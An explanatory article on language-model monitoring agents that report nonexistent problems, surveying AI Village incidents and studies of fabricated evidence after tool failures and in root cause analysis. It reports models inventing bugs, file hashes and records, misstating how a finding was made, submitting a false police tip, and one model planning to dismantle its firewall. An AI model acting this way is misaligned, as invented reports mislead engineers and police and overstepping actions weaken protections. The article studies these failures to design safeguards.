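# Evidence-citation requirements for monitoring agents built on language models

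## Monitoring agents and confabulated problem reports

A monitoring agent is a language model that watches a computer system and reports problems. It uses software tools to query data about the system, reads the results, and queries again. Engineers use such agents to search server logs, trace the causes of outages and monitor other agents. Some of their reports describe nonexistent problems in detail, with error names, times and a technical explanation. Whoever receives such a report has to redo much of the investigation to discover that the problem isn't real. One remedy is a citation requirement, which allows the agent to file a claim only if it includes the data source, identifier, timestamp and query behind it.

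Language models have produced reports of this sort in the AI Village, an ongoing public experiment in which the models, each with its own computer, work on shared goals and talk in a group chat. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that joined in April 2025, has mostly done work other than monitoring there, including writing serial fiction, playing in a chess tournament and reviewing code. But it has reported faults in its surroundings from the start. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, two observers with no tie to the project, recounts how it led the other models through a week of debugging in which they "documented" 26 bugs. After the director of the Village told the models that their problems were mainly user error, Gemini 2.5 Pro retracted the reports and, in its memory file, described its catalogue of named failures as "flawed constructs born from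 my own mistakes".

On the last day of the chess tournament, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to the help desk that "game-breaking bugs" were keeping it from playing. The staff replied that, with so little time left, it could do its best with workarounds, but they did not say whether the bugs existed. This time the model did not retract its report. It accused the staff of not taking the report seriously and left the tournament.

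AI Digest's profile *Gemini 2.5 Pro* says the model blames its tools before checking and "retracts only when shown logs". Claude Sonnet 5.5, another language model, wrote that summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain inaccuracies. The "only" is a little strong, since the same profile describes the model withdrawing a charge of sabotage after its own tests disproved it, though the withdrawal did not last. The profile also calls the model's trouble with text input and its browser real. Such an agent is hard to work with because a reader cannot simply ignore all its reports.

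### How a monitoring agent works

The data a running system records about itself is its telemetry, and it comes in three main forms. Tech Edition (2025) describes OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework, as the standard way of collecting all three. Take an imaginary online shop whose checkout page starts to fail one afternoon:

```
Log     14:03:07  ERROR  checkout  request 7f3a: payment timed out after 3000 ms
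Metric  checkout error rate   14:01 0.5%   14:02 0.4%   14:03 6.1%
Trace   request 7f3a   web 3050 ms > checkout 3020 ms > payment 3000 ms
```

The log line is a message about one event. The metric is a number that the system measures repeatedly, here once a minute. The trace follows a single customer's request through the parts of the shop and records how long each part took, including time spent waiting for the next. Almost all the delay in request 7f3a arose in the payment service.

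Suppose the shop has an alert that fires when the error rate passes 5%. When it fires at 14:03, a program sends the language model its instructions, the wording of the alert, and a list of the tools it may use. The model can only produce text, so it responds with a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and its inputs. This call might request a search of the checkout logs for errors between 14:00 and 14:05. The program runs the search and adds the output to the model's input. The model then makes a second tool call, using the identifier 7f3a from the log line to fetch the trace of that request. It may then check whether other requests failed in the same place, or it may stop and report that checkout has been failing since 14:03 because the payment service is not responding.

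Some agents run on a schedule instead of in response to an alert. For example, the program might ask the model every hour to check recent telemetry for anything unusual. The loop is the same, but most of the time the right report is that nothing is wrong.

Splunk, which makes monitoring software, sells an agent of this type called AI SRE (SRE stands for site reliability engineer, the person who keeps a service running). Splunk says it detects issues, finds a probable root cause (the original fault behind a failure), and writes a step-by-step repair plan.

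The weak point of the loop is its last step, when the model writes the report. The model generates the report as text, just as it generates a tool call, and in the basic design no part of the program checks the report against the earlier tool outputs. An agent that has made only two queries, both about checkout, can still write a paragraph about the database. The loop's design allows this, but the reasons a model would do it lie in its training and instructions.

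### What counts as a confabulated report

Neurologists speak of confabulation when a patient with a damaged memory fills the gaps with invented recollections and believes them. The word has passed to language models by analogy, without the part about belief. A confabulated report is a problem report whose central claim the agent made up or filled in, without an observation that bears it out, and presents as something it found. Several other kinds of bad report resemble it from the outside. The online shop again supplies the cases:

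| Report | What the agent did | Does the problem exist? | Does an observation bear out the central claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated, and a false alarm | Reports that the shop's search page is down, without having queried it | No | No |
| Confabulated, about a real fault | Blames the payment timeouts on a full disk, without having looked at the disk | Yes | No |
| False alarm from misleading data | Reports a jump in errors that the metric does show, because a faulty counter counts each error twice | No | Yes, but the data are wrong |
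| Wrong diagnosis | Blames a settings change at 14:02, which is in the logs; the true cause is an expired certificate | Yes | Partly: the change and its timing |
| Deliberate lie | Has read that its own restart command caused the timeouts, and reports a network fault to hide it | Yes | No, and the agent has evidence to the contrary |

Whether a report is confabulation depends on how the agent arrived at its claim, not on whether the claim is true. If the disk on the payment server happens to be full, the report about the disk was still confabulation, because the agent never looked. Precision, a common measure for monitoring, can miss this because it is the share of filed reports that describe a real problem. It counts the disk report as a success, since checkout really was failing, and an engineer who spends an hour clearing disk space can't tell from the score that the agent never checked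 the disk.

Telling a confabulation from a lie is harder, because a lie requires that the agent had the truth available and set out to mislead. Kozobarich and Horwitz found a possible lie by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the chain of thought displayed before it acted, the agent often treated its difficulties as simple misclicks, but it kept reporting bugs in the chat. This would suggest that it had the correct diagnosis and reported a false one, if the displayed text reflected its reasoning. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a smaller model was rewriting the chain of thought for display, in which case the text was not a record of what went on in Gemini 2.5 Pro at all, and they leave the question open. Outsiders will usually face the same uncertainty, so it seems sensible to speak of a lie only where there is separate evidence of intent.

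### Four kinds of confabulation

An agent can invent the event itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a chat icon on its toolbar that did not exist. When it tried to click the icon, the calculator opened, and this became known in the Village as the "chat-to-calculator bug". The model also reported receiving messages through the imaginary chat, while using the real chat to tell the other agents that it could not reach them. No log could contain an event that never happened, so this kind of false report should be the easiest to catch.

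Misreading is less blatant. According to AI Digest, Gemini 2.5 Pro twice raised the alarm that all of its repositories on GitLab, a service for storing code, had vanished, when it had misread the output of the command that lists them. The agent did run the command and get real output, so an engineer who checked only that would have found nothing wrong. In an honest false alarm, the output, read correctly, supports the claim. The doubled error counter in the shop does show a jump in errors, and a careful human would have reported it too.

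A model can also report a real problem but invent its cause, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when its actions on its computer kept failing. In a text it titled the "Hostile Environment Manifesto", it blamed a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system" and claimed to have "irrefutable proof". AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that staff asked the other models to help. Gemini 2.5 Pro decided to dismantle its firewall to get at the adversary, and several models urged it not to. After nine minutes it concluded that everything worked, and the correction was still in its memory a week later. An invented cause carries a danger that an invented event often does not, because it suggests a remedy. Had the model acted alone, it might have removed a working protection to fight an intruder that did not exist.

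In the remaining kind of report, the agent blames the system for its own mistake. Most of the 26 bugs seem to belong here, if the director was right. The AI Village staff later agreed with him, writing that Gemini 2.5 Pro "mostly misclicks in the UI". After the model stopped blaming the adversary for its failures, it began blaming bugs. These reports are hard to refute from the records because a misclick has real effects. A screenshot will show that the wrong window opened, but not that a click two centimetres to the left would have worked.

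To check a fault that an agent reports, someone else has to try the same thing. When the director told Gemini 3 Pro, a later Google model in the Village, that Gemini models were prone to mistaking their own errors for bugs, it asked for a human volunteer, who could not reproduce the faults. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote in its memory that it had debunked the bugs by rigorous testing, and did not mention the director. This is a single episode, but it is a reason not to use an agent's own notes as evidence of what the agent saw or did.

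The four kinds overlap. In the calculator case, the model's own click opened the calculator, but the model blamed a fault in an icon it had invented. False reports can also spread between models. Kozobarich and Horwitz watched Claude models in the Village accept the Geminis' false reports of a broken environment as evidence and stop attempting tasks they could have done. Their article is far from rigorous science, as they acknowledge, and nobody has counted how often this happened. Still, a company whose agents read each other's reports has reason to catch false ones early.

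### An invented homicide tip

The following case did not involve monitoring, but it tests the limits of the definition. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to the company's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," the model wrote, and named a street that it had taken from the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page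 did not describe a suspect.

The model plainly invented the central claim, based on no observation other than the text of a web page. It is less clear whether it presented the claim as something it had found. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but says further analysis may change this view. The police, however, received a witness statement. The definition has to depend on the claim a report presents to its reader. If it depended on the agent's intent, every invented report could be excused because the agent might have thought it was doing an exercise.

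The tip therefore has the form of a confabulated report, though the model made up evidence about a real murder rather than raising a false alarm. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also not acting as a monitoring agent, since nobody had asked it to look for a problem and it queried no telemetry. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites as one of four categories of unintended action, alongside actions such as exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, and says that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

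A citation requirement for monitoring agents would not have stopped the tip, because it went in through a public form rather than a reporting channel that the model's operator controlled. Only the recipient could have asked for evidence. The police do assess tips before acting on them. Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* quotes the department as calling a tip "a lead to assess — not an established fact". But a spam filter caught this one before the police assessed it, and officials have not explained why. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

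### How widely engineers rely on such agents

Splunk surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries and found that 62% frequently rely on AI agents to work out why their systems broke, as Help Net Security reported in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (October 2026). The figure varies with the question and the respondents. In another industry survey, covered by ITOps Times, 45% of IT professionals said they use AI to speed up root cause analysis. Splunk also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells both monitoring agents and the tools for watching them. Still, the two surveys together suggest that the practice is not niche.

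The same respondents were less sure of their ability to check the results. While 85% said it is important to see when a model invents an answer, 58% said they can reliably catch it. The 58% figure measures confidence rather than skill, because Splunk asked people to judge themselves, and those who miss invented answers are unlikely to know it. More than half also said they have no way to measure whether their agents get the cause right. If both figures refer to the whole sample, at least 8% of respondents must have said both that they reliably catch invented answers and that they cannot measure whether the agent is right. The two answers are barely compatible, since a person could trust their own judgment without tracking the agent's accuracy.

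Engineers use the term "verification tax" for the time they spend checking an agent's reasoning before they trust it. Most of those surveyed still said agents help them spot problems sooner, but 14% said recovery from failures had slowed since agents were introduced.

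## Why language models report problems that do not exist

Researchers have proposed several reasons why language models report faults they never observed. Developers may score models in a way that rewards guessing. The wording of a task may imply that there is a fault to find. When a tool fails or returns nothing, the model may make up the missing output. A model may also reread something that it or another agent made up earlier and treat it as fact.

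Experimenters have isolated the effects of task wording and the content of tool replies by changing one condition at a time. The case that scoring contributes is theoretical, and the case that rereading does is based on incidents observed outside experiments. None of the experiments used a monitoring agent on a live system, so applying their results to one requires some inference.

### Scoring that makes guessing pay

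*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, a student should never leave a blank. Under the same scoring, a model's guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore one that knows just as much but admits its uncertainty.

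The result changes when errors cost points. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the same guess earns

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6

and the model does better to abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose that test makers choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the question, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 75%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for that threshold, which does not fit its own formula.) In an ordinary exam *t* is zero, and every guess is worth making.

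"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. The nine include SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's bug fix passes a set of tests. Giving the model a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than admitting uncertainty when the search is inconclusive.

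Their explanation has two parts, and scoring is the second. The first is that a model trained to imitate text will produce some plausible falsehoods even if that text contains none. This is worst for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but not if developers optimise for tests that give no credit for doing so. No training text contains the current state of a particular server, so a model that has not queried the server can only guess.

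Suppose the developer of the online shop's monitoring agent gives it a point for every real problem it reports and takes nothing off for false reports. In one day, the agent receives ten odd readings, each with a 10% chance of being a real fault. It scores one point on average if it reports all ten, and nothing if it reports none. If the developer took off 3 points for each false report, reporting all ten would score −26 on average.

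The pressure to invent faults depends on how the developer scores a report that nothing is wrong. If a correct report of this kind earns a point, the agent scores highest by calling each of those readings harmless, for an average of 0.9 points each. The pressure arises when the developer scores a clean report as if the agent had not answered, for example by simply counting the bugs found.

The argument's main weakness is that Kalai and colleagues work out which answer earns the most points, not what models learn. They did not train two copies of a model under different scoring rules and compare how often each made things up. They also note that several common training methods have reduced hallucinations, so benchmarks are not the only influence on how often models hallucinate. Even if the argument is right, it predicts only that a model will guess and does not explain why it so often guesses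 that something is broken.

### Tasks that imply a fault

A request to fix a bug implies that the bug exists. Similarly, an alert implies to a monitoring agent that there is a problem. The agent starts work because a threshold was crossed, but the problem may have already passed.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested a closely related error: changing code to fix a bug that has already been fixed. They took 200 real bug reports from open-source software, applied the correct fix to the code, and then gave an agent the old report. The right response was to leave the code alone, although the agent could still edit tests and documentation. Across five models, the agents made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65% of cases, even though they had a working test environment and a project history in which the latest entry was the fix.

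They then varied the instructions for two of the models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent correctly left the code alone:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report and nothing else | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to resolve the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
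| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or abstain if there is nothing to fix | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The code and the bug reports stayed the same, so any differences beyond chance must come from the wording of the instructions. Telling the agent to reproduce the bug had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Telling the agent that it could succeed by doing nothing helped. More computation made little difference, as GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at its highest. Gloaguen and colleagues found from the logs that many agents never tried to reproduce the bug, and that some changed the code even after establishing that the bug was gone.

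Permission to abstain also made the models more likely to leave failed fixes alone. In 150 further cases, the code contained a wrong or incomplete fix, so the agent should have acted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these cases when it had only the bug report and in 81.3% when it had permission to abstain. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. The permission did no measurable harm on bugs that nobody had yet tried to fix. Anyone who adds this permission to a monitoring agent's instructions should therefore test it on half-repaired faults as well as on healthy systems.

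An agent can tidy up code without claiming that the bug was there, so an unnecessary edit is not quite a false report. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that agents make such edits because they were trained on tasks that nearly always require a change. That explanation would fit the scoring argument well, but they did not test it.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured explicit verdicts. They collected more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked five models whether the code met the written requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and corrected code if the answer was no. The next table shows how often each model rejected correct solutions from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises:

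| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct solutions even when asked the plain question, which does not imply a fault, so the wording of the task cannot be the whole cause. All five rejected more when they also had to offer a fix. On MBPP, a larger set of exercises, GPT-4o's rejection rate for correct solutions rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, and Gemini and Mistral did slightly better with it on HumanEval. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) had already reported more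 false rejections when the prompt asked for explanations and corrections.

The prompts asked for the verdict first and then the explanation. If a model kept to that order, writing the explanation cannot have caused the rejection, so the request for an explanation must have shifted the verdict.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that the models gave for rejecting correct code. In nearly half (48.2%), the models claimed a logic error, often without giving an example input on which the code would fail. In another 14.1%, they said the code broke a requirement that was not in the task. Like confabulated reports, these explanations give technical reasons for a fault that does not exist.

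The stricter prompts did help GPT-4o catch faulty solutions. On MBPP, it accepted 19 of them when it gave only a verdict and almost none when it also had to give an explanation and a fix. But its false rejections rose from 184 to 451. The longer prompt seems to have made the model more likely to reject any solution, correct or not, and most of the extra rejections were wrong.

A short written requirement often allows more than one reading, so a model that rejects the official solution may be right. Jin and Chen accept that this could inflate their rates. It does not explain why the rates rose from one prompt to the next, because the requirement and the code were the same each time. The age of the models is a more serious limitation, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may reject correct code less often.

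### Tools that fail without an error message

Suppose the agent in the online shop searches the payment logs and gets an empty reply. There may have been no errors, the query may have contained a typo, or the log service may have been down. The model has to write something next, and the reply does not show which of these happened.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested how a model responds when a tool fails, using 1,024 questions that each asked for an exact value only a tool could supply, such as an account balance or the processor load of a named server. They forced the model to call the tool and made sure the reply was useless. Their main results cover the 688 questions that fell within the tool's stated purpose. With instructions like those of a deployed agent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 14.10% of these dishonestly. In nearly all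 of those answers, it asserted a value that the reply did not support, and in the rest it declined to give a value but gave a false reason.

The rate of dishonest answers depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported the failure. The model never answered dishonestly when the reply carried an error status. When the status was "ok" but a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" replaced the value, it answered dishonestly in 45.3% of cases. The rate was 23.3% for garbled values and 8.1% for empty results. The scoring argument alone does not predict this difference, since a made-up account balance has practically no chance of being right whether or not the tool reports an error.

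The count of dishonest answers includes replies in which the model repeated the garbled text as if it were the balance, so the share of invented values is presumably lower. The measurement also has weaknesses. Most of the results come from one small, older model, another Gemini model graded the answers, and one person checked the grading on only 30 of them. Three other models showed the same broad effects in a reduced version of the test.

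*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on longer tasks with real files and databases, where a tool was made to fail along the way. Across 2,100 runs, the share that ended in a confident wrong answer ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. In one case, the tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, but the true figure was $48,750.

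To find out whether the content of the reply was responsible, they ran a separate test in which the failure always came at the same point of the task and in the same tool, and only the reply changed:

| What the faulty tool returned | Runs ending in a confident wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Part of the data, with no warning | 35.2% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% |
| A message that the data were unavailable | 16.0% |

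This is good evidence that misleading content causes wrong answers, though the size of the effect varies a lot by model. DeepSeek-V4 answered wrongly in 25% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in none when it returned a refusal. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, made up missing information almost regardless of what the tool returned, answering wrongly in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with a refusal.

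Kaynar and colleagues found little sign that agents invent answers out of something like desperation after many failed attempts. When a call visibly and persistently failed, agents that repeated it three or more times gave a wrong answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. The researchers did not control how often an agent retried, so this does not show that retrying prevents wrong answers. When a call returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated it at most once in 554 of 609 runs, then based their answer on the data they had.

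When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from reasoning in text before acting, wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs. An instruction never to make up a value lowered the rate to 13.7%. The instruction helped most when the tool returned an explicit error. It did not help when the tool returned partial data (the rate went from 38% to 40%), probably because the agents did not notice the gap.

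The two experiments seem to give conflicting results on cut-off data. Truncated replies were among the safest in the test by Sethi and colleagues, at 3.5%, while partial data did the most harm in the other experiment. This is probably because Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the requested value, which made its absence obvious, whereas half a sales table can look complete.

These figures do not measure confabulation alone. The agent that added up half the table correctly reported the data it received. Unless something in the reply showed that it was truncated, that is closer to an honest false alarm than to a confabulated report, and Kaynar and colleagues count the two together. The result is equally wrong for whoever receives the report, but the remedy differs because an agent that invented its figure has no query to cite, whereas this one could have cited a real query and its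 real output.

The simplest remedy in either experiment is a short instruction. Sethi and colleagues told the model to write a line before each answer stating whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed, and listed what counts as a failure. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the reply, without giving it a failure state to declare, reduced them only to 6.54%. This fits the finding on stale bug reports, where agents held back once they had an acceptable way to do nothing. But every reply in the benchmark was useless, so "failed" was always correct, and the result doesn't show how often the same instruction would make a model discard good data.

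*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that, after a failed download, wrote the missing document themselves. In the most severe cases, they made up whole medical records or policy reports, saved them under the requested file names, and analysed them as if they had come from the real source. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. Such an agent could meet a citation requirement by citing the file it made up.

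### Inventions that other agents take for facts

A language model carries nothing over from one session to the next except text that a program feeds back to it. In the AI Village, each agent keeps its own memory notes and rereads them later. If a note mentions a list of contacts, the agent cannot tell from the note whether it saw the list in an earlier session or made it up.

In the spring of 2025, four agents in the Village (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4) were trying to organise an event for 100 people. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people for no apparent reason and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Claude Sonnet 3.7 took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent about two hours a day for four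 days looking for the contacts, while several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed.

Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to "rebuild" the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did something similar and added three venues it had written to, and o3 later added some local media outlets. By then a list did exist, but nobody on it had signed up. After the four days, the agents accepted that the original had never existed.

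During the search, o3 also reported SHA-256 hashes for files that were not there, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. (A language model wrote that summary too, and it carries a warning about possible errors.) A SHA-256 hash is a string of characters computed from a file's contents, so o3 could not have obtained one without the file. If the account is right, o3 invented the result of a tool call that cannot have taken place. The experiments on failed tools provide little evidence about such cases, because Sethi and colleagues forced the call and Kaynar and colleagues studied what happens after a call goes wrong.

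An organiser of the Village explained the agents' belief in lost sign-ups by telling them that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". AI Digest similarly says that o3 made things up unusually often and that the other agents tended to accept its claims without checking and write them into their notes. o3 had also invented a budget for the event, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 was already negotiating with a venue by email when it learned that the venue cost $7,500.

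The empty file matters most for monitoring. Once Claude Sonnet 3.7 had created it, an agent could find and cite a real file with the right name and a real creation date, where a search would previously have found nothing. Monitoring agents can leave the same kind of trace when they open tickets or write incident notes. If one agent records a database fault that does not exist, the next agent to search the records will find that entry.

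This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it in isolation. A test would compare two identical groups of agents, with a false entry in the notes of only one group. In the Village, o3 was present throughout and could repeat its claims in the chat, so the notes may have mattered less than they seem to. Some information also failed to spread. Gemini 2.5 Pro made artwork for the event and emailed some of it to all the other agents, but they ignored it, and Gemini eventually gave up and forgot the pictures. AI Digest was still trying to work out why the agents held on to a nonexistent list but lost track of the artwork.

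## How often diagnostic agents invent evidence or causes

To count how often an agent invents evidence or causes, researchers have to know what really happened. This is often possible for cloud failures, because engineers can break a test system on purpose, for example by overloading a processor or stopping a process, and record its telemetry. Researchers can then ask an agent for the root cause and compare its answer with the known fault. They can also compare the evidence in the answer with the data the agent received.

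The agents in these tests invented data, misread data and invented causes, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the AI Village. When agents must cite their evidence, each of these errors has to be caught differently. If the agent in the online shop invents a disk alert from 14:02, anyone who looks up the alert will find it missing. If it describes a falling memory metric as rising, the citation is genuine, so someone has to compare the claim with the numbers. If it invents a cause, every citation may be genuine and correctly read, and the error is in how the agent got from the data to the explanation.

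### Invented data

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, tested six models that anyone can download, from the small Llama 3.2 to Command R+, which is about 35 times larger. They used 152 faults from GAIA, a dataset recorded on a small test application, and 148 from OpenRCA, a benchmark whose "Market" part comes from a demonstration online shop. A program first picked out unusual log lines, metrics and traces and gave them to the model as a list of alerts, so the agents did not search the raw telemetry themselves. The model then had to name three possible causes in order of likelihood.

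The model worked in one of three ways. In the simplest, it received the alerts and a map of the system and answered at once, without tools. In ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and calling tools that showed how parts of the system depend on each other. In Plan-and-Execute, it wrote a plan and carried it out step by step. Including variations in the format and content of the input, there were 48,000 runs.

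GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 of the transcripts with 16 types of reasoning failure. For each piece of evidence an agent mentioned, GPT-5 had to search the supplied alerts up to three times. If it found no alert that even roughly matched the component, measurement and time, it labelled the evidence as fabricated. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the labelled transcripts and reported a kappa of 0.92, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. That is reassuring, but they reviewed only about 1% of the labelled transcripts.

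Riddell (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, a thesis on the same study, gives the rates. The table shows the share of runs in which GPT-5 found each failure at least once:

| Failure | No tools | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | 51.8% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
| Assumed tool output treated as real | 0.0% | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| Misread metric | 31.1% | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Cause that came after its supposed effect | 26.3% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
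| Causal link without support | 83.9% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| Real evidence, but too weak for the claim | 85.3% | 85.1% | 69.8% |

The agents cited nonexistent data in about half of the runs without tools and in slightly fewer of the runs with them. The tools may have helped less than this suggests, because one of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, was tested only without them. The University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, a summary of the project, lists fabricated evidence as one of the two most common failures, but it comes third in Riddell's figures, behind weak evidence and unsupported causal links.

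These rates are shares of runs, and each run was supposed to contain three hypotheses. A run counts the same whether the agent made up one alert in its least likely hypothesis or evidence in all three. If every ReAct run delivered three hypotheses, a rate of 44.1% could mean that the agents fabricated evidence for anywhere from 15% to 44% of hypotheses. Asking for three causes may also have raised the rate. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models often filled the second and third places with poorly supported causes, even when they may have been confident in only one.

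Some agents made up the result of a tool call. GPT-5 used this label when an agent wrote that it could not call its tools, assumed what they would have returned, and then treated the assumption as fact. At the lowest severity, the label could also apply when the agent did not use the assumed output. For example, an agent might assume that a log shows a refused connection and then cite the refused connection in its diagnosis. o3 did something similar in the AI Village when it reported hashes of files that were not there. Unlike o3, these agents admitted the assumption along the way, but an engineer who received only the diagnosis might never see the admission.

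Fabricated evidence was not among the clearest signs of a wrong answer. For each failure, Riddell and colleagues compared how often runs with it and runs without it reached a correct diagnosis. The four strongest warning signs were:

- settling on one hypothesis too early
- repeating the same steps without progress
- choosing evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a belief after contrary evidence had arrived

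Each was associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in correct answers. Weak evidence was associated with *more* correct answers, which Riddell and colleagues attribute to their scoring. A run counts as correct if any of its hypotheses is right and as flawed if any is flawed, so a run with a correct first hypothesis and a flawed third one counts as both. Fabricated evidence has the same scoring problem, so the comparison does not show that it is harmless. An agent can also name the right component for an invented reason, as in the example of the shop whose disk happened to be full.

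Invented data should be the easiest of the three errors for a citation requirement to catch. GPT-5 had to look for approximate matches because the agents described their evidence in free text. If an agent has to give an alert's source, identifier and time, an ordinary program can look up the alert. The study does not show what the agents would have done under such a rule. They might have dropped the invented alerts or cited real ones that did not support the claim.

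### Misread data

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, ran agents built on five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on the raw telemetry from all 335 incidents in OpenRCA. The incidents come from telecom, banking and online shopping systems. The telemetry takes up 68.5 GB and has more than 523 million lines, far too much for a model to read, so the agent has two parts. A controller reasons and gives instructions in ordinary language. An executor turns them into Python code, runs it on the telemetry and sends back a summary.

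The agents rarely succeeded. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got the faulty component, the time and the reason all right in 12.5% of incidents, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 3.9%. To find out why, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 answer yes-or-no questions about each of the 1,675 runs, such as whether the agent had misinterpreted what the data meant. They verified every classification themselves, but they do not report how often they disagreed with the model or with each other. The main failures in the agents' own reasoning and execution were:

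| Failure | All runs | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Misread data | 71.2% | 66.9% to 79.5% |
| Skipped a relevant component or measurement | 63.9% | 53.7% to 73.5% |
| Took a symptom for the cause | 39.9% | 34.2% to 45.4% |
| Wrote code that did not run correctly | 27.2% | 1.8% to 65.5% |
| Relied on one type of telemetry | 26.9% | 12.2% to 39.3% |
| Looked at the wrong period | 23.3% | 14.0% to 33.9% |
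| Did not check a finding against another source | 18.6% | 11.9% to 35.4% |

Misreading was the most common failure overall. The controller typically received real output but gave a coherent explanation that did not match the values. Kim and colleagues had no separate category for invented data, so some of these runs may also contain values that the agent never received.

Riddell's rate for misread metrics is much lower, at about 30%, but the two figures measure different things. Hers covers only metrics, and the alerts already stated whether each one had gone up or down. Some agents still misread a metric marked "down" as a sign of high usage. The true rate in her study is probably higher, because GPT-5 stopped examining a hypothesis once it found fabricated evidence in it, and any misreading in that hypothesis went uncounted. The two studies also share the 148 Market incidents, so they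 are not fully independent.

Kim and colleagues tried two new prompts with Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 banking incidents, but neither solved the problem. The first made the agent state a hypothesis for each category of measurement. This broadened the search, but the agent misread what it found about as often as before. The second described the common mistakes and told the agent to avoid them. The agent acknowledged these warnings in its reasoning and then made the same mistakes. In the experiments on failed tools, a short instruction had nearly eliminated dishonest answers, perhaps because a model can more easily check whether a tool call succeeded than whether it has interpreted a table of numbers correctly.

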